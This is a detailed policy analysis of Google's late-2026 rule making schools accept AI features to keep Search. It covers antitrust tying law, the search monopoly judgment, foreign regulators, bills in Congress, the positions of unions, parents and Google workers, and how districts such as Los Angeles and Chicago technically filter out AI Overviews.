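The leading test for whether two products are separate comes from *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), in which a hospital made surgical patients use one firm of anaesthetists. Although the patients needed an anaesthetist only because they were having surgery, the Supreme Court treated the two services as separate because patients and surgeons often wanted to choose the anaesthetist themselves. Since the test depends on what customers want, Google's argument that its AI is deeply integrated into Search doesn't settle whether the two are separate products.

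Schools have useful evidence on this point. Districts have asked for links without AI, and some have removed the summaries on their own. Google's own Web filter also supports their case. But in March 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against two news publishers on the same point. A court hearing a school district's case wouldn't have to follow that ruling, and a district could describe the demand for plain links from its experience as a customer. Still, the ruling is the closest there is, and Google would certainly cite it.

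Integration also affects whether a court weighs a tie's benefits against its harm. Courts have long treated some ties as illegal without considering their benefits. In *Microsoft*, the appeals court declined to apply that rule to software built into an operating system, because adding a feature can improve a product and a rigid rule might punish the first company to add one. It sent the tying claim back for a trial in which the judge would weigh the benefits against the harm, and the government then dropped the claim. Google would ask for the same weighing. It could cite its research that users like AI Overviews, and schools could cite the experiment in which people who had the summaries rated their searches no better than people without them.

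Market power is the easiest element to prove. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google has monopoly power in general search, where it handled about 90% of American queries. Google could argue that schools are a different market with different options, but the ruling would put it at a disadvantage.

Mehta found that search is a market and that Google has a monopoly in it, even though users have never paid to search. But the lack of a price would make a tying claim harder. The Clayton Act's section on tying covers only the sale or lease of goods, so schools would have to rely on the older and more general Sherman Act. Microsoft charged nothing extra for its browser, but its customers paid for Windows. Schools pay for neither Search nor the AI tools supposedly tied to it, so a court would have little precedent to go on.

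On its face the policy meets the coercion test, since a school can't turn on Search and decline the AI. Google would reply that schools can use a different search engine. That argument concerns market power, because Google couldn't force schools to accept the AI if other search engines were good enough. Google might also say that students are free to ignore the summaries. A district whose rules forbid students to use generative AI has good grounds to reject that argument, since Los Angeles found that telling children not to look at the summaries didn't work.

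Harm to competition would be hard to prove in this case. The Supreme Court explained in *Jefferson Parish* that forcing customers to take something they wouldn't have bought from anyone doesn't harm competition, because no rival loses a sale.

Suppose one district bans generative AI for all students. Google makes it take AI Overviews to get Search, but no rival loses business, because the district was never going to buy an AI tutor from another company. Suppose a second district likes AI and pays a small company for a tutoring program. It turns on Search, finds that Guided Learning is included at no charge, and cancels the contract. The second district has the stronger tying claim because the tie took business from a rival, even though the first district objects more strongly to AI.

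The House members seem to have recognized this. Their letter, quoted by ABC News, accuses Google of using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" that offer AI tutoring. This is a better legal theory than Mamdani's, but it needs evidence of lost sales, and Guided Learning in Search only began as a pilot in November. A tutoring company would probably be the most convincing plaintiff because it could point to contracts that schools had cancelled, whereas a school district would struggle to show the kind of injury competition law exists to prevent. A judge in a tying case would disregard harms to children such as worse essays and lost sleep, even though they are serious.

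The letter to the Justice Department hints at another theory, that Google is using AI to protect its search monopoly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT compete with search engines for students' questions, and a student who gets a chatbot inside Google has less reason to try another. US law forbids a company to keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. Such a claim doesn't require two separate products, but it does require more than a popular new feature, since even a monopolist may improve what it sells. Google's policy could also help rivals rather than shut them out, because any district that refuses the AI has to look for another search engine.

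### The search monopoly judgment

Google is already under a court order over its conduct in search. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and 38 states and territories filed a similar case about two months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Judge Mehta heard both cases and found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their devices.

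In September 2025 he decided what Google had to do about it:

- Google may not sign exclusive deals for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- It may not license its other apps on condition that a company also distributes one of those four.
- It must share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors.
- It must supply those competitors with search results and search adverts for a time, so that they can compete while they build up their own.

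He let Google keep Chrome and Android, which the government had wanted it to sell or be ready to sell. The Monopoly Busters Caucus (2025), a group of House Democrats whose chairs include Jayapal, called the decision "a mere slap on the wrist". Fifteen months later, Jayapal helped lead the letter about schools.

The second rule is the closest to the schools' problem because it deals with making one Google product a condition of another. It probably doesn't apply, because Mehta wrote it for companies that put Google's apps on phones and computers, and the four products it covers don't include AI Overviews or AI Mode. There would have been a stronger argument for applying it if Google had required schools to turn on the Gemini app to get Search, as some early reports suggested, but Google clarified that administrators can set the two independently.

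Nothing in the order controls what Google displays on its own results page. Mehta rejected a proposal to let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI, which would have been a small step toward regulating that page.

The order could help schools indirectly. A competitor that receives Google's results could offer them to schools without any AI text. This would get Google's links to students without a change in Google's policy, but no company would have to do it, and qualified competitors might prefer to build their own AI answers.

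Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed the following month, seeking stronger remedies. The dispute was still going on in July, when Patrick Gallaher of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that Google's attempt to overturn the remedies should fail and that the states were right to seek more. If Google wins, the monopoly finding could be overturned, and a school would lose the easiest part of its tying claim. The states could win tougher remedies, but they have not publicly sought any aimed at AI in schools.

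### Publishers have a similar complaint

News sites, encyclopedias and other publishers have had roughly the same problem as the schools since 2024. They want to appear in Google's links without letting Google use their articles to write AI Overviews. Google collects pages for both purposes with the same software, so a publisher that blocked the software would disappear from Search. A publisher could instead add a code telling Google not to quote its page, but that also removed the preview text under the ordinary link, which makes people less likely to click. Google's separate control for Gemini didn't cover AI Overviews.

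American courts have not helped them so far, either in the tying ruling or in the Chegg and Penske cases, which Mehta dismissed in September. Both companies argued that Google sends visitors to websites only in exchange for material for its AI, but he found no such agreement. A school might find it easier to prove an agreement, because its administrator accepts Google's terms and then turns Search on, but it would still have to show harm to competition.

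On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is examining whether Google pays publishers fairly for that use and whether they can refuse it without losing their place in Search. Such investigations have no deadline and often take years.

Britain can act more quickly. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct without first proving that it broke the law. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while staying in the ordinary results. Google replied that it was exploring such controls.

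The British authority treats AI Overviews as part of search and can still tell Google to give people a choice about them. In the United States, a tying claim fails if Search and its AI are found to be one product, and that question has caused plaintiffs the most difficulty.

The European and British measures protect the companies whose work goes into the summaries, so they don't directly help a school in Ohio. Google could follow all of these rules and still show students an AI Overview written from pages whose publishers allow it. But the measures make it harder for Google to argue that regulators can't sensibly separate Search from its AI features, especially if Google builds the controls.

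### Bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills would restrict Google more than existing law does. Both predate the school policy.

In July 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced the SEARCH Act. Schmitt's office says the bill would put into law the remedies the government sought in the search case (*Senators Schmitt, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans*). Schmitt had himself sued Google as Missouri's attorney general. The bill would stop dominant search engines from paying to be the default and make them share data and results with competitors. It would also require devices to let users choose a search engine at setup and once a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEARCH Act of 2026* (2026).

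This would make it easier to leave Google, but it wouldn't obviously require Google to offer Search without AI. However, the bill bans a search company from favouring its own products, and a school might argue that Google does this by putting Gemini's answers above everyone else's links. Google would say that the answers are part of the search engine, which would again raise the question of whether the two are separate products.

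The other bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, is broader and aims to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Its sponsors include Klobuchar and several other Democrats, as well as Hawley and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. An earlier version, which that committee approved in 2022, would have stopped platforms from making access depend on the use of their other products, except for products "part of or intrinsic to" the platform. Google claims that Search and AI are deeply integrated, which might qualify its AI tools for such an exception, so the wording of the final bill would matter a lot.

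The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told the paper that the bill would harm American competitiveness and that similar European rules had led companies to delay new AI tools there. He was talking about the economy in general, but a district with a moratorium might see such a delay as a reason to support the bill.

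Neither bill is close to becoming law. PolicySoup's *Restore competition in online search and digital advertising markets* (2026) records that the SEARCH Act went to the Judiciary Committee when its sponsors introduced it, but lists no hearings. Congress has been debating versions of the other bill since 2021.

### What could act before early 2027?

Google plans to introduce its new controls within weeks or a few months, and most of the available routes are much slower:

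| Route | What it could do for schools | Before the change takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents' lawsuit | Order an off switch for AI in Search | Only through an emergency order, which looks unlikely |
| A new tying case | The same | No; a full case would take years |
| The FTC or Justice Department | Investigate, then sue or negotiate a settlement | They could start an investigation, but would be unlikely to finish one |
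| The existing search judgment | Help competitors that might offer an AI-free page | Not aimed at this problem, and under appeal |
| Congress | Write a clear rule for schools | Very unlikely |
| State legislatures | Set conditions for technology in public schools | Possible in a few states, more likely later in 2027 |
| State and district purchasing rules | Make an AI off switch a condition of buying from Google | Yes |

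Judges mostly use emergency orders, known as preliminary injunctions, to keep things as they are until a trial. If a judge stopped Google from introducing the new policy, students would keep getting Search with AI Overviews and the Gemini products would not be turned off by default, which would leave the parents and districts worse off. To help them, the judge would have to order Google to offer something new, and courts are much more reluctant to do that before hearing the evidence.

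An investigation could matter even if it were never completed, because Google is defending several competition cases and its lawyers may not want emails about the school policy to turn up in another one. The FTC can also act against unfair treatment of consumers, which would let it look at the effect on children without proving a tie. The agency's head of consumer protection answered the senators. Its best-known action against Google over children was about privacy and led to a $170 million settlement with YouTube in 2019, which New York State joined.

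State legislatures have more freedom than judges. A state that ordered Google to change its results page for everybody would probably face a free speech challenge, since the Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about what to show as expression. A state that only decided what its own public schools may use would face less legal risk. Seven states passed laws on school technology in 2026, so a bill like this is plausible, but most legislatures don't meet until January and new laws often take effect in the summer.

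Purchasing rules are the only route that schools fully control. New York City has promised to drop classroom software whose AI it can't disconnect, and it could apply that promise to Google. That alone would threaten only Search, which is free to the city and earns Google little directly from schools. It would be more effective to include products that districts pay for, such as Chromebooks, the licences for managing them and the paid editions of Workspace. The district could tell Google that it will renew only if it gets Search without generated text.

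How well pressure from government customers works depends on which governments join in. New York City and Los Angeles together have about 1.3 million students, less than 4% of the 35 million American children who, by the parents' count, use Google's products for school. Google could do without them, though it would hate the publicity. It would find a joint demand from several large states much harder to refuse. Because the states would be acting as customers, they wouldn't need to prove that Google had broken any law.

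## What did teachers' unions, parents and Google's own workers demand?

Teachers' unions, parents' groups and more than 500 Google workers objected to the Search policy within three weeks of the announcement. They agreed that Google shouldn't decide whether students use AI, but they wanted different things. The Google workers asked for an off switch for the AI in Search. The people who organised the parents' rallies mostly wanted Google's AI out of schools altogether, and some of them questioned the Chromebooks too.

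### What the teachers' unions said

Both large US teachers' unions objected to compulsory use of AI, not to AI itself. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is collecting signatures for a petition, *Tell Google to stop forcing AI into classrooms*, which calls the policy "a false choice". The petition's only demand is that Google stop forcing students and educators to use its AI in class.

The National Education Association (NEA) similarly said that "schools should never be forced to use AI", according to *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) by Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions. The NEA wants educators, districts and parents to choose the tools and to have time to check that they are safe, fair and useful. The AFT also asked Google to adopt stronger privacy safeguards. Neither union appears to have asked for formal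 negotiations or a delay to the change.

The local unions in the two districts with moratoriums, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT, the AFT's New York City branch) and United Teachers Los Angeles, do not appear to have issued their own statements on the policy, although their members would have to teach without Google Search if those districts left it off.

Some of the unions' statements go well beyond what Google announced. The AFT said that Google "bans access to its tools altogether", and Education International wrote that schools must adopt AI to keep Google's "search and education services". Google's list of affected services does not include Docs, Drive, Gmail or Classroom. Schools that lose Search have to find another way for students to look things up, but this is much less disruptive than losing Classroom in the middle of a term would be. A school in that position would also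 lose its assignments and have almost no choice but to accept the AI.

The AFT's petition is more carefully worded and mentions only Search. But it says that both educators and students would lose Search, whereas Google's announcement covers student accounts.

### The AFT's agreement with Microsoft

Eight weeks before Google's announcement, the AFT made a deal with Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors. Microsoft has a rival to most of what Google offers schools, including an operating system, office software, a chatbot and a search engine. On 9 September, AFT president Randi Weingarten and UFT president Michael Mulgrew joined Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to announce a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard". The AFT says the standard's protections are legally enforceable and that it negotiated them because federal and state governments had made no meaningful rules for AI in schools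 (AFT, 2026).

The most detailed criticism comes from World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site is a Trotskyist publication that is hostile to the union's leaders, so its reading of the terms deserves some caution. By its account, the agreement stops Microsoft from training AI models on students' and teachers' data, and also prohibits using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students. The site objects that:

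- the agreement leaves out general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day;
- districts get the protections only if they ask for them;
- it expires after two years;
- union members did not vote on it.

If the site is right about the general-purpose products, that is the most serious of these problems. It would also make the agreement a poor model for the dispute with Google, because Search is a general-purpose product, so Google could sign the same terms and still show AI Overviews to every student. The two-year limit matters less, since AI products change so quickly that the parties would probably need to renegotiate by then anyway.

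The site also objects to AI companies funding Microsoft's partner in the agreement, the AFT's National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, and three of Google's AI competitors are paying for its first five years: Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. Weingarten has said that the union approached the companies.

This gives the AFT a financial reason to go easier on Microsoft than on Google, so a district choosing between the two companies shouldn't treat the union as a neutral adviser. But the union also has a non-financial reason, since Microsoft already kept Copilot off by default for school students when Google was turning on the Gemini tab in Classroom. The funding also can't explain why Google's own employees made much the same complaint about Search.

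### The parents' rallies

Parents and educators protested outside Google offices in six cities on 11 November, according to *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026). *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11* (Four Norms) had urged parents across the country to bring their children and a sign. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) puts the New York crowd at about 50, from groups including Schools Beyond Screens, Distraction Free Schools and New York Communities for Change.

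A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools, the coalition behind the New York rally, asked for much more than Search without AI, which is how Carrillo and Schmitz summarise the protesters' demand. The coalition wrote in its invitation, *Tell Google*, that Google "has no place in NYC Public Schools". It also claimed that Google is funding several of the AI pilots planned for the city's high schools. If so, the advisers due to recommend the city's next steps in April 2027 will rely partly on trials paid for by a company with a stake in the result.

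The Chicago organisers went further still. In Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, they argue that there is no evidence that Chromebooks and Google Classroom have improved students' results. They also say that dozens of apps approved for Chicago's schools share student data with AI models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents neither knew about this nor had a say in it. Offering a version of Search without AI wouldn't resolve that complaint about consent.

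Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, called on schools to act and asked nothing of Google. In *Statement on Google Turning Off Search for Schools that Reject Google AI* (Verghese, 2026), Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, told schools to turn off Google's AI "the minute that option becomes available". He thought they shouldn't worry about losing Search, and wanted them to take the chance to show students more private search engines and deeper ways of doing research than searching and clicking.

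Parents have more influence over their own school boards than a rally of fifty people outside an office has over Google. In August, Chicago Public Schools dropped a plan to give high school students Gemini, after what the rally's organisers describe as an uproar from families. Eng (2026), in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, reports that at least 11 people who won school board seats in November had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI. The new board will have 21 members, so they would be a majority if they all kept the pledge. Karen Zaccor, a re-elected member, is working on a resolution about AI, screen time and privacy with parents' groups including Schools Beyond Screens. The district told Eng it had not yet decided how to respond to Google.

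### The petition inside Google

The Alphabet Workers Union published its petition, "Let Students Search", on 19 November. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that the workers ask Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search without losing the rest of it. They addressed the petition to Sundar Pichai, to Elizabeth Hamon Reid, who runs Search, and to Chris Phillips, who announced the policy.

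The workers argue that withholding Search contradicts Google's mission of making the world's information universally accessible. They also worry that Google will lose schools' business and that some workers will lose their jobs as a result. Rob Rose, a software engineer on the Google Education team, said that decisions like this "erode the trust schools place in Google". He is better placed than most critics to know what schools think of the company, though he hasn't pointed to any district that has cancelled a contract.

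By 21 November, more than 550 people had signed the school petition. Quartz (2026) put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 191,000 in July, so about one worker in 350 had signed, or fewer, because contractors could sign too. The union's members also delivered a petition in November for stronger protection against layoffs, which had more than 4,500 signatures. However, that petition concerned the signers' own jobs, and the school petition had been public for only two days.

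The union has about 1,400 members, far too few to bargain for the whole workforce, so its influence depends on publicity and on persuading managers. Its members could have helped most by explaining how technically difficult it would be to offer Search without AI. Young quotes two members who are software engineers, Rose and union president Parul Koul, but both talk about trust and teachers' authority instead.

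Google could satisfy some of these groups with an off switch, but not others:

| Group | What it wants | Would Search without AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Workers Union | An off switch for the AI in Search | Yes |
| AFT | No compulsory AI; stronger privacy safeguards | On compulsion, yes |
| NEA | Educators, districts and parents choose the tools | Mostly |
| Fairplay | Schools turn off Google's AI and use other ways to search | No |
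| New York rally organisers | Google's AI out of the city's schools | No |
| Chicago rally organisers | A say for parents over data and classroom technology | No |

### Who should decide?

Nearly all of these groups argue that the choice belongs to schools. Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" for a for-profit company to dictate how technology works in schools. Merod reports that Kelly Gonez, the Los Angeles school board member, called it unacceptable for vendors to try to override a district. Google responds that schools do decide, because nothing on its list will reach students until an administrator turns it on.

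Google already gives the public a way to see results without the AI summaries, and schools are asking it to let them lock that setting. Google can fairly say that every supplier decides what to sell, but this request is more like asking a publisher for the edition it sells in shops than ordering a history textbook without chapter seven.

The critics don't agree on who should make decisions for schools. Koul said that decisions about AI belong to "the educators leading" a classroom, while the NEA included districts and parents. Teachers, districts and parents often disagree with each other. A middle school teacher in New York who wants a class to test AI Mode can't do so this year because the city doesn't allow it. In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium without a vote of the elected board.

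An off switch in the admin console would let district administrators decide. It wouldn't help a teacher who disagreed with them, or a parent who wanted less AI in a district that liked it. But parents can vote out a school board and not Phillips, so the switch would still be an improvement on the present policy.

### Safety, teachers' work and dependence on Google

On safety, the AFT and the rally organisers rely heavily on Common Sense Media's tests, which is reasonable because the tests covered the AI in Search itself. The organisers also cite the lawsuit over a girl's conversations with AI Mode, but no court has yet tested the allegations. Golin's claim that AI "isn't safe for kids and undermines education" is too broad, because students in some experiments learned more with AI than without it.

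The Chicago organisers also worry about bots and apps replacing teachers and counsellors. They argue that children who trust an adult at school are more likely to attend, and to tell someone when they are in trouble. This is a good argument against an AI counsellor, or against a reading app that takes the place of time with a teacher. It has little to do with AI Overviews, since no district is going to lay off a teacher because Google can summarise a topic. AI Mode is a harder case, because a distressed student could confide in it at length without any adult at the school finding out.

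Education International warns that public education is becoming a captive market. Chicago's schools, like many others, rely heavily on Google's technology, and Eng writes that the company's move appeared aimed at exploiting that dependence. The warning makes more sense as a prediction, because Google has so far withheld only Search, which holds none of a school's files. If Google later made AI a condition of using Drive, a district with ten years of student work stored there would find it very hard to refuse. A worried district could ask Google to rule this out in its next contract, while the district can still bargain.

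### Teachers and parents who want AI, and Google's reply

Many teachers want to use AI, judging by the AFT's plan to train 400,000 of them. Some educators also worry about students who go without it. Jean-Claude Brizard, for example, argued that New York's moratorium would leave poorer children behind. But no organised group of teachers or parents appears to have defended the Search policy in public. Supporters of AI have little reason to campaign, because a school that likes AI can turn on all the tools and keep Search.

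The same teachers would lose nothing if Google offered an off switch, since their schools could leave the AI on, but they would lose a lot under a three-year moratorium. The unions' demand is therefore compatible with what these teachers want, but the New York and Chicago organisers' demands are not.

One could also argue that the dispute is overblown, because a school that turns on only Search will be in about the same position as in 2026. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Google is about to put new chatbots in every classroom against schools' wishes, but it doesn't help a district that was already unhappy with the AI in Search.

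Google has made no concessions on the main demand, but according to Young, a spokesperson told the education news site EdSurge that the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback. When Eng asked about the Chicago protest and why schools couldn't have Search without AI, Google referred her to Phillips's blog post, which doesn't explain why. In 2025, when asked why nobody could turn AI Overviews off permanently, Google said that people found them so helpful that they came back and searched more often. That may be a good reason to show them to adults, but getting students to search more is rarely a teacher's goal.

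## How do Los Angeles and other districts keep Google Search but remove its AI?

Google does not let schools turn off the AI in Search, so some districts have started using software to remove it by changing what a student's browser requests or displays. Los Angeles removed AI Overviews from student devices in November 2026, and Chicago began preparing to do the same in early December. These filters should keep working after Google's new controls arrive, but Google could break them by redesigning the results page. They also do not work on students' own phones.

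### How AI Overviews disappeared in Los Angeles

Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that LAUSD was still reviewing Google's announcement six days later. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that wants limits on screen time, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November. By Monday, the AI summaries no longer appeared in Google results on student devices.

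The district did not announce that it had blocked AI Overviews. Bridie Lee, a leader of the parents' group, told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that the change was "the talk of the playground". Her group asked parents to film their children's laptop screens, and the clips showed Google results with no AI Overview. The group then contacted the district, which confirmed the block but did not say how it worked or how long it would last.

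Officials publicly confirmed the block on Wednesday 18 November and said they were still evaluating whether Google Search itself helps students learn, according to KFI AM 640's *LAUSD Disables Google AI Overviews, Reviews Google Search* (2026). The district calls the block a temporary suspension, meant to keep students' online experiences "age-appropriate and safe", but has given no end date. In *Los Angeles Schools Quietly Switched Off Google's AI Overviews*, Faisal (2026) expects the AI committee to discuss the block's future at its next meeting on 9 December.

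Lee credited the parents and declared "we won!" According to *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers* (Hunt, 2026), the district described the change as part of its normal work on digital safety and said Google had played no role. The timing suggests that the parents at least hurried the decision. But a weekend is very little time to choose, test and install a new filter across a district this size, so the technology staff had probably prepared the block before the meeting or already had software that could do it.

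Reports differ on how many students it covers. Faisal writes that it applies to every school-issued device, while Hunt writes that it covers "most" students. The district hasn't explained who might be left out.

### When the blocking began, and with which tool

Merod writes that LAUSD has "reportedly used a third-party app" to block AI Overviews since it introduced its restrictions in September, but the block probably began later. On 9 September, Klein reported that the district was telling students not to interact with the summaries, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it had already blocked them. Parents didn't notice that the summaries were gone until mid-November.

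The earlier date fits AI Mode much better. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a board committee that LAUSD had disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year but left it available to staff. So the district blocked the chatbot first and the summaries about three months later. Hunt dates the block on summaries to the last week of November, but officials had confirmed it well before then.

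Nobody has publicly identified the tool, so other districts that want to copy Los Angeles don't know how to reproduce the block. The Associated Press says only that the district was "likely" using third-party software, because the district's statement mentioned that it keeps such tools under review. Lightspeed is an obvious candidate, since LAUSD already uses it to enforce the moratorium on Chromebooks, but neither the district nor the company appears to have confirmed this.

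### Four ways to filter a results page

The simplest method is to block AI Mode's web address. Opening AI Mode adds the code "udm=50" to the address of a Google search. Common Sense Media is right that Google gives schools no dedicated setting to stop AI Mode, but an administrator can add that code to Chrome's general list of addresses that student accounts can't open.

Blocking web addresses can't remove AI Overviews, which appear on the same page as the search results. It may also miss some routes into AI Mode. If a student types into the follow-up box and Google opens the chat within the current page, the browser may never request a blocked address.

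A district can remove AI Overviews by sending every search to Google's Web filter, a links-only results page that Google also offers the public. Chrome lets an administrator set the address it uses for searches, so the district can add the filter's code, "udm=14", to every search that a student types into the address bar. This setting doesn't affect searches made on Google's home page, but a browser extension (a small program that runs inside the browser) can cover those by rewriting the addresses of all Google searches. The extension has to exempt image and video searches, or a student looking for a picture of a cell would get a page of links.

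A less disruptive method is a browser extension that finds the AI Overview on each results page and removes it from the screen, so the student keeps the maps, fact boxes and other features that the Web filter removes. Identifying the overview is difficult because the extension has to rely on clues such as the heading or a label in the page's code. Google can also add the overview a moment after the links, so the extension has to keep checking the page, and on a slow laptop a student may glimpse the answer before it disappears. An extension that searches for the English words "AI Overview" could also miss it when a student uses Google in Spanish, which would matter a good deal in Los Angeles.

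The last method works on the school network instead of in the browser. Google encrypts its pages, so an ordinary network filter can detect that a laptop has contacted Google but can't read the search or the results. It can therefore only block all of Google or allow all of it. To block only the AI features, the school installs its own security certificate on each laptop, which lets the network equipment decrypt the traffic, inspect it, encrypt it again and pass it on. The equipment can then block requests for AI Mode, redirect searches to the links-only page or, with more effort, remove the overview from the page. This method can cover tablets and browsers that don't run Chrome extensions.

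### One search on a filtered Chromebook

Suppose a district blocks AI Mode's address and uses an extension to hide AI Overviews. A seventh grader with a biology assignment would see something like this:

1. The student signs in to a school Chromebook. Chrome applies the district's settings and loads the extension, which the student can't remove.
2. The student types "mitochondria" into the address bar. The address doesn't contain the AI Mode code, so Chrome allows the search.
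3. Google sends back the ordinary page. In *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026), the first thing on that page is an AI Overview with a diagram and a short list of what mitochondria do, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica.
4. The extension finds the overview and hides it, and the links move up the page. To find out what mitochondria do, the student will probably have to open one of them.
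5. The student clicks the AI Mode tab. This time the address contains the forbidden code, and Chrome shows a page saying that the school has blocked it.
6. After school, the student repeats the search on a phone and gets the AI Overview.

If the district redirected searches to the Web filter instead, the browser would add "udm=14" at step 2. Google would then send a page without an overview, so the extension would not need to hide one.

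Step 4 is the goal of the process. Altavena writes that AI Overviews may hinder curiosity in children who can barely remember Google without them, because these children have less reason to look through the results. The filter restores that reason, though a student can still copy the first sentence of the Wikipedia article.

Hiding the AI Overview also leaves the advertisements in place, so the filtered page is still more cluttered than the list of links that some parents may remember. Kordeliski, a school librarian, told K-12 Dive about searches with so much sponsored content below the overview that she had to go to the second or third page to find what she wanted. The websites that students open may still contain AI-written text, which Klein notes may not be labelled.

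### What each method costs and misses

No method is best on every count. This comparison follows from how each one works, and particular products may do better or worse:

| Method | What it removes | Cost to the district | Access to students' activity | What could break it | On devices at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block AI Mode's address | AI Mode, but not AI Overviews | Little beyond staff time | None beyond the browser's normal records | A new address, or a chat that opens inside the page | Works on managed Chromebooks |
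| Send searches to the Web filter | AI Overviews, plus some useful features | Little, unless it needs an extension | Little for a browser setting; more for an extension | Google changing or withdrawing the code | Works on managed Chromebooks |
| Hide the summary with an extension | AI Overviews only | A licence, or staff time to build it | The extension can read search pages | Almost any redesign of the overview | Usually works on managed Chromebooks |
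| Inspect traffic on the network | Either or both, depending on the rules | Equipment or a subscription, plus upkeep | Potentially everything students do online | Changes to Google's addresses or pages | Works only if the laptop sends its traffic through the school's filter |

A small district would do best to start with the first two rows, the address block and the links-only search. Even a single technician could set up both in an afternoon, and neither requires a new contract. Students would lose some fact boxes, but that seems acceptable for a filter that someone can maintain between repair jobs.

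Privacy is the strongest objection to inspecting traffic. A district that decrypts Google searches can read what a fourteen-year-old asks about pregnancy or depression, and equipment that also decrypts other sites could expose messages and passwords. Many schools already accept some loss of privacy to block pornography or detect threats, but removing AI summaries is a poor reason to start inspecting traffic. A district that does inspect it can limit the harm by decrypting only Google's search pages and keeping no record of the queries. Extensions pose a similar but smaller risk, because software that can delete part of a search page can usually read the rest. A filter company's contract should specify whether the company stores that information.

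A school can apply its settings to Chrome on a family computer if the student signs in to the browser with a school-managed account. LAUSD's block on AI tools works this way, but Faisal writes that the district's AI Overviews block covers only district devices. No school filter will help on a sibling's laptop or a personal phone, so a teacher who sets research for homework should assume that some students will see the AI answer.

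Even a good filter will miss some AI Overviews. If each of the roughly 378,000 students under the Los Angeles moratorium did one search a day that produced an Overview, and the filter blocked 99% of them, about 3,800 students a day would still see one. That is much better than asking students to ignore the summaries, and most teachers would be satisfied with it, but it is less satisfactory for a district that has promised parents that students won't see generative AI at all.

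### What Chicago, Fairfax County and New York have done

Chicago, like Los Angeles, addressed chatbots before the AI summaries in Search. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reported around 10 November that the district was blocking generative AI tools on student accounts. The summaries evidently remained, because board member Karen Zaccor was asking for an update on them more than three weeks later.

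Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, answered her at a committee meeting on 3 December. He said his office would update its filters that night, test the update over the following week and then use it across the district to block AI summaries in Google Search (Kelleher, 2026, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*). If the tests go well, students should stop seeing AI Overviews around the middle of December. Wagner didn't identify the software or the method. Chicago hasn't adopted a moratorium, so it is filtering the summaries before it settles its wider policy. It is developing that policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts.

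The week of testing is a sensible precaution because a faulty rule could block Google entirely or remove ordinary results along with the summaries. Without testing, students working on a research project would discover the fault before the technology office did.

Fairfax County, Virginia, instead developed its own browser plug-ins to remove the summaries. A district that builds its own filter avoids a licence fee and doesn't have to share students' searches with another company. But its staff have to repair the plug-in whenever Google changes the results page, and few districts employ programmers who could do that during a school day.

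New York City doesn't appear to have announced a filter for AI Overviews. Chancellor Kamar Samuels called Google's policy "an ultimatum" and said the city "will look at other options", Hunt reports. Filtering is harder for New York than for Los Angeles because New York's rules differ between 8th grade and high school. Filters can usually apply separate settings to each group of accounts, so the city could remove the summaries for younger students and leave them on for a high school class studying how AI works.

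Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies how technology affects families, told Klein in September that districts could turn off the most problematic AI features that students use. Los Angeles has since shown that this is possible for AI Overviews, at least for now. Jones would prefer to let schools or communities decide, especially in very large districts. Filters could allow these local choices better than a single district-wide rule could, if somebody tracks the exceptions.

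### What filter companies sell

Google's announcement has created a market. Altavena's article says that software companies are competing to offer districts a workaround.

xFanatical's Safe Doc, which predates much of the publicity, includes a setting called "BlockGoogleSearchAIOverview". xFanatical says administrators can use it to remove AI Overviews from Google Search in Chrome. This is plausible, because browser extensions often hide parts of web pages. The company also describes administrators who used the setting to help students avoid distractions and finish projects on time, but it gives no measurements to show that the setting made a difference.

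Vendors have little reason to advertise how often a filter fails, so a district should test one before paying for it. It should use "how" questions because, at the rates Xu and colleagues found, 100 of them would produce about 84 AI summaries for the filter to remove, while 100 ordinary searches would produce only about 14. The district should run the questions in every language its students use, on its slowest and newest Chromebooks, and on any tablets it has.

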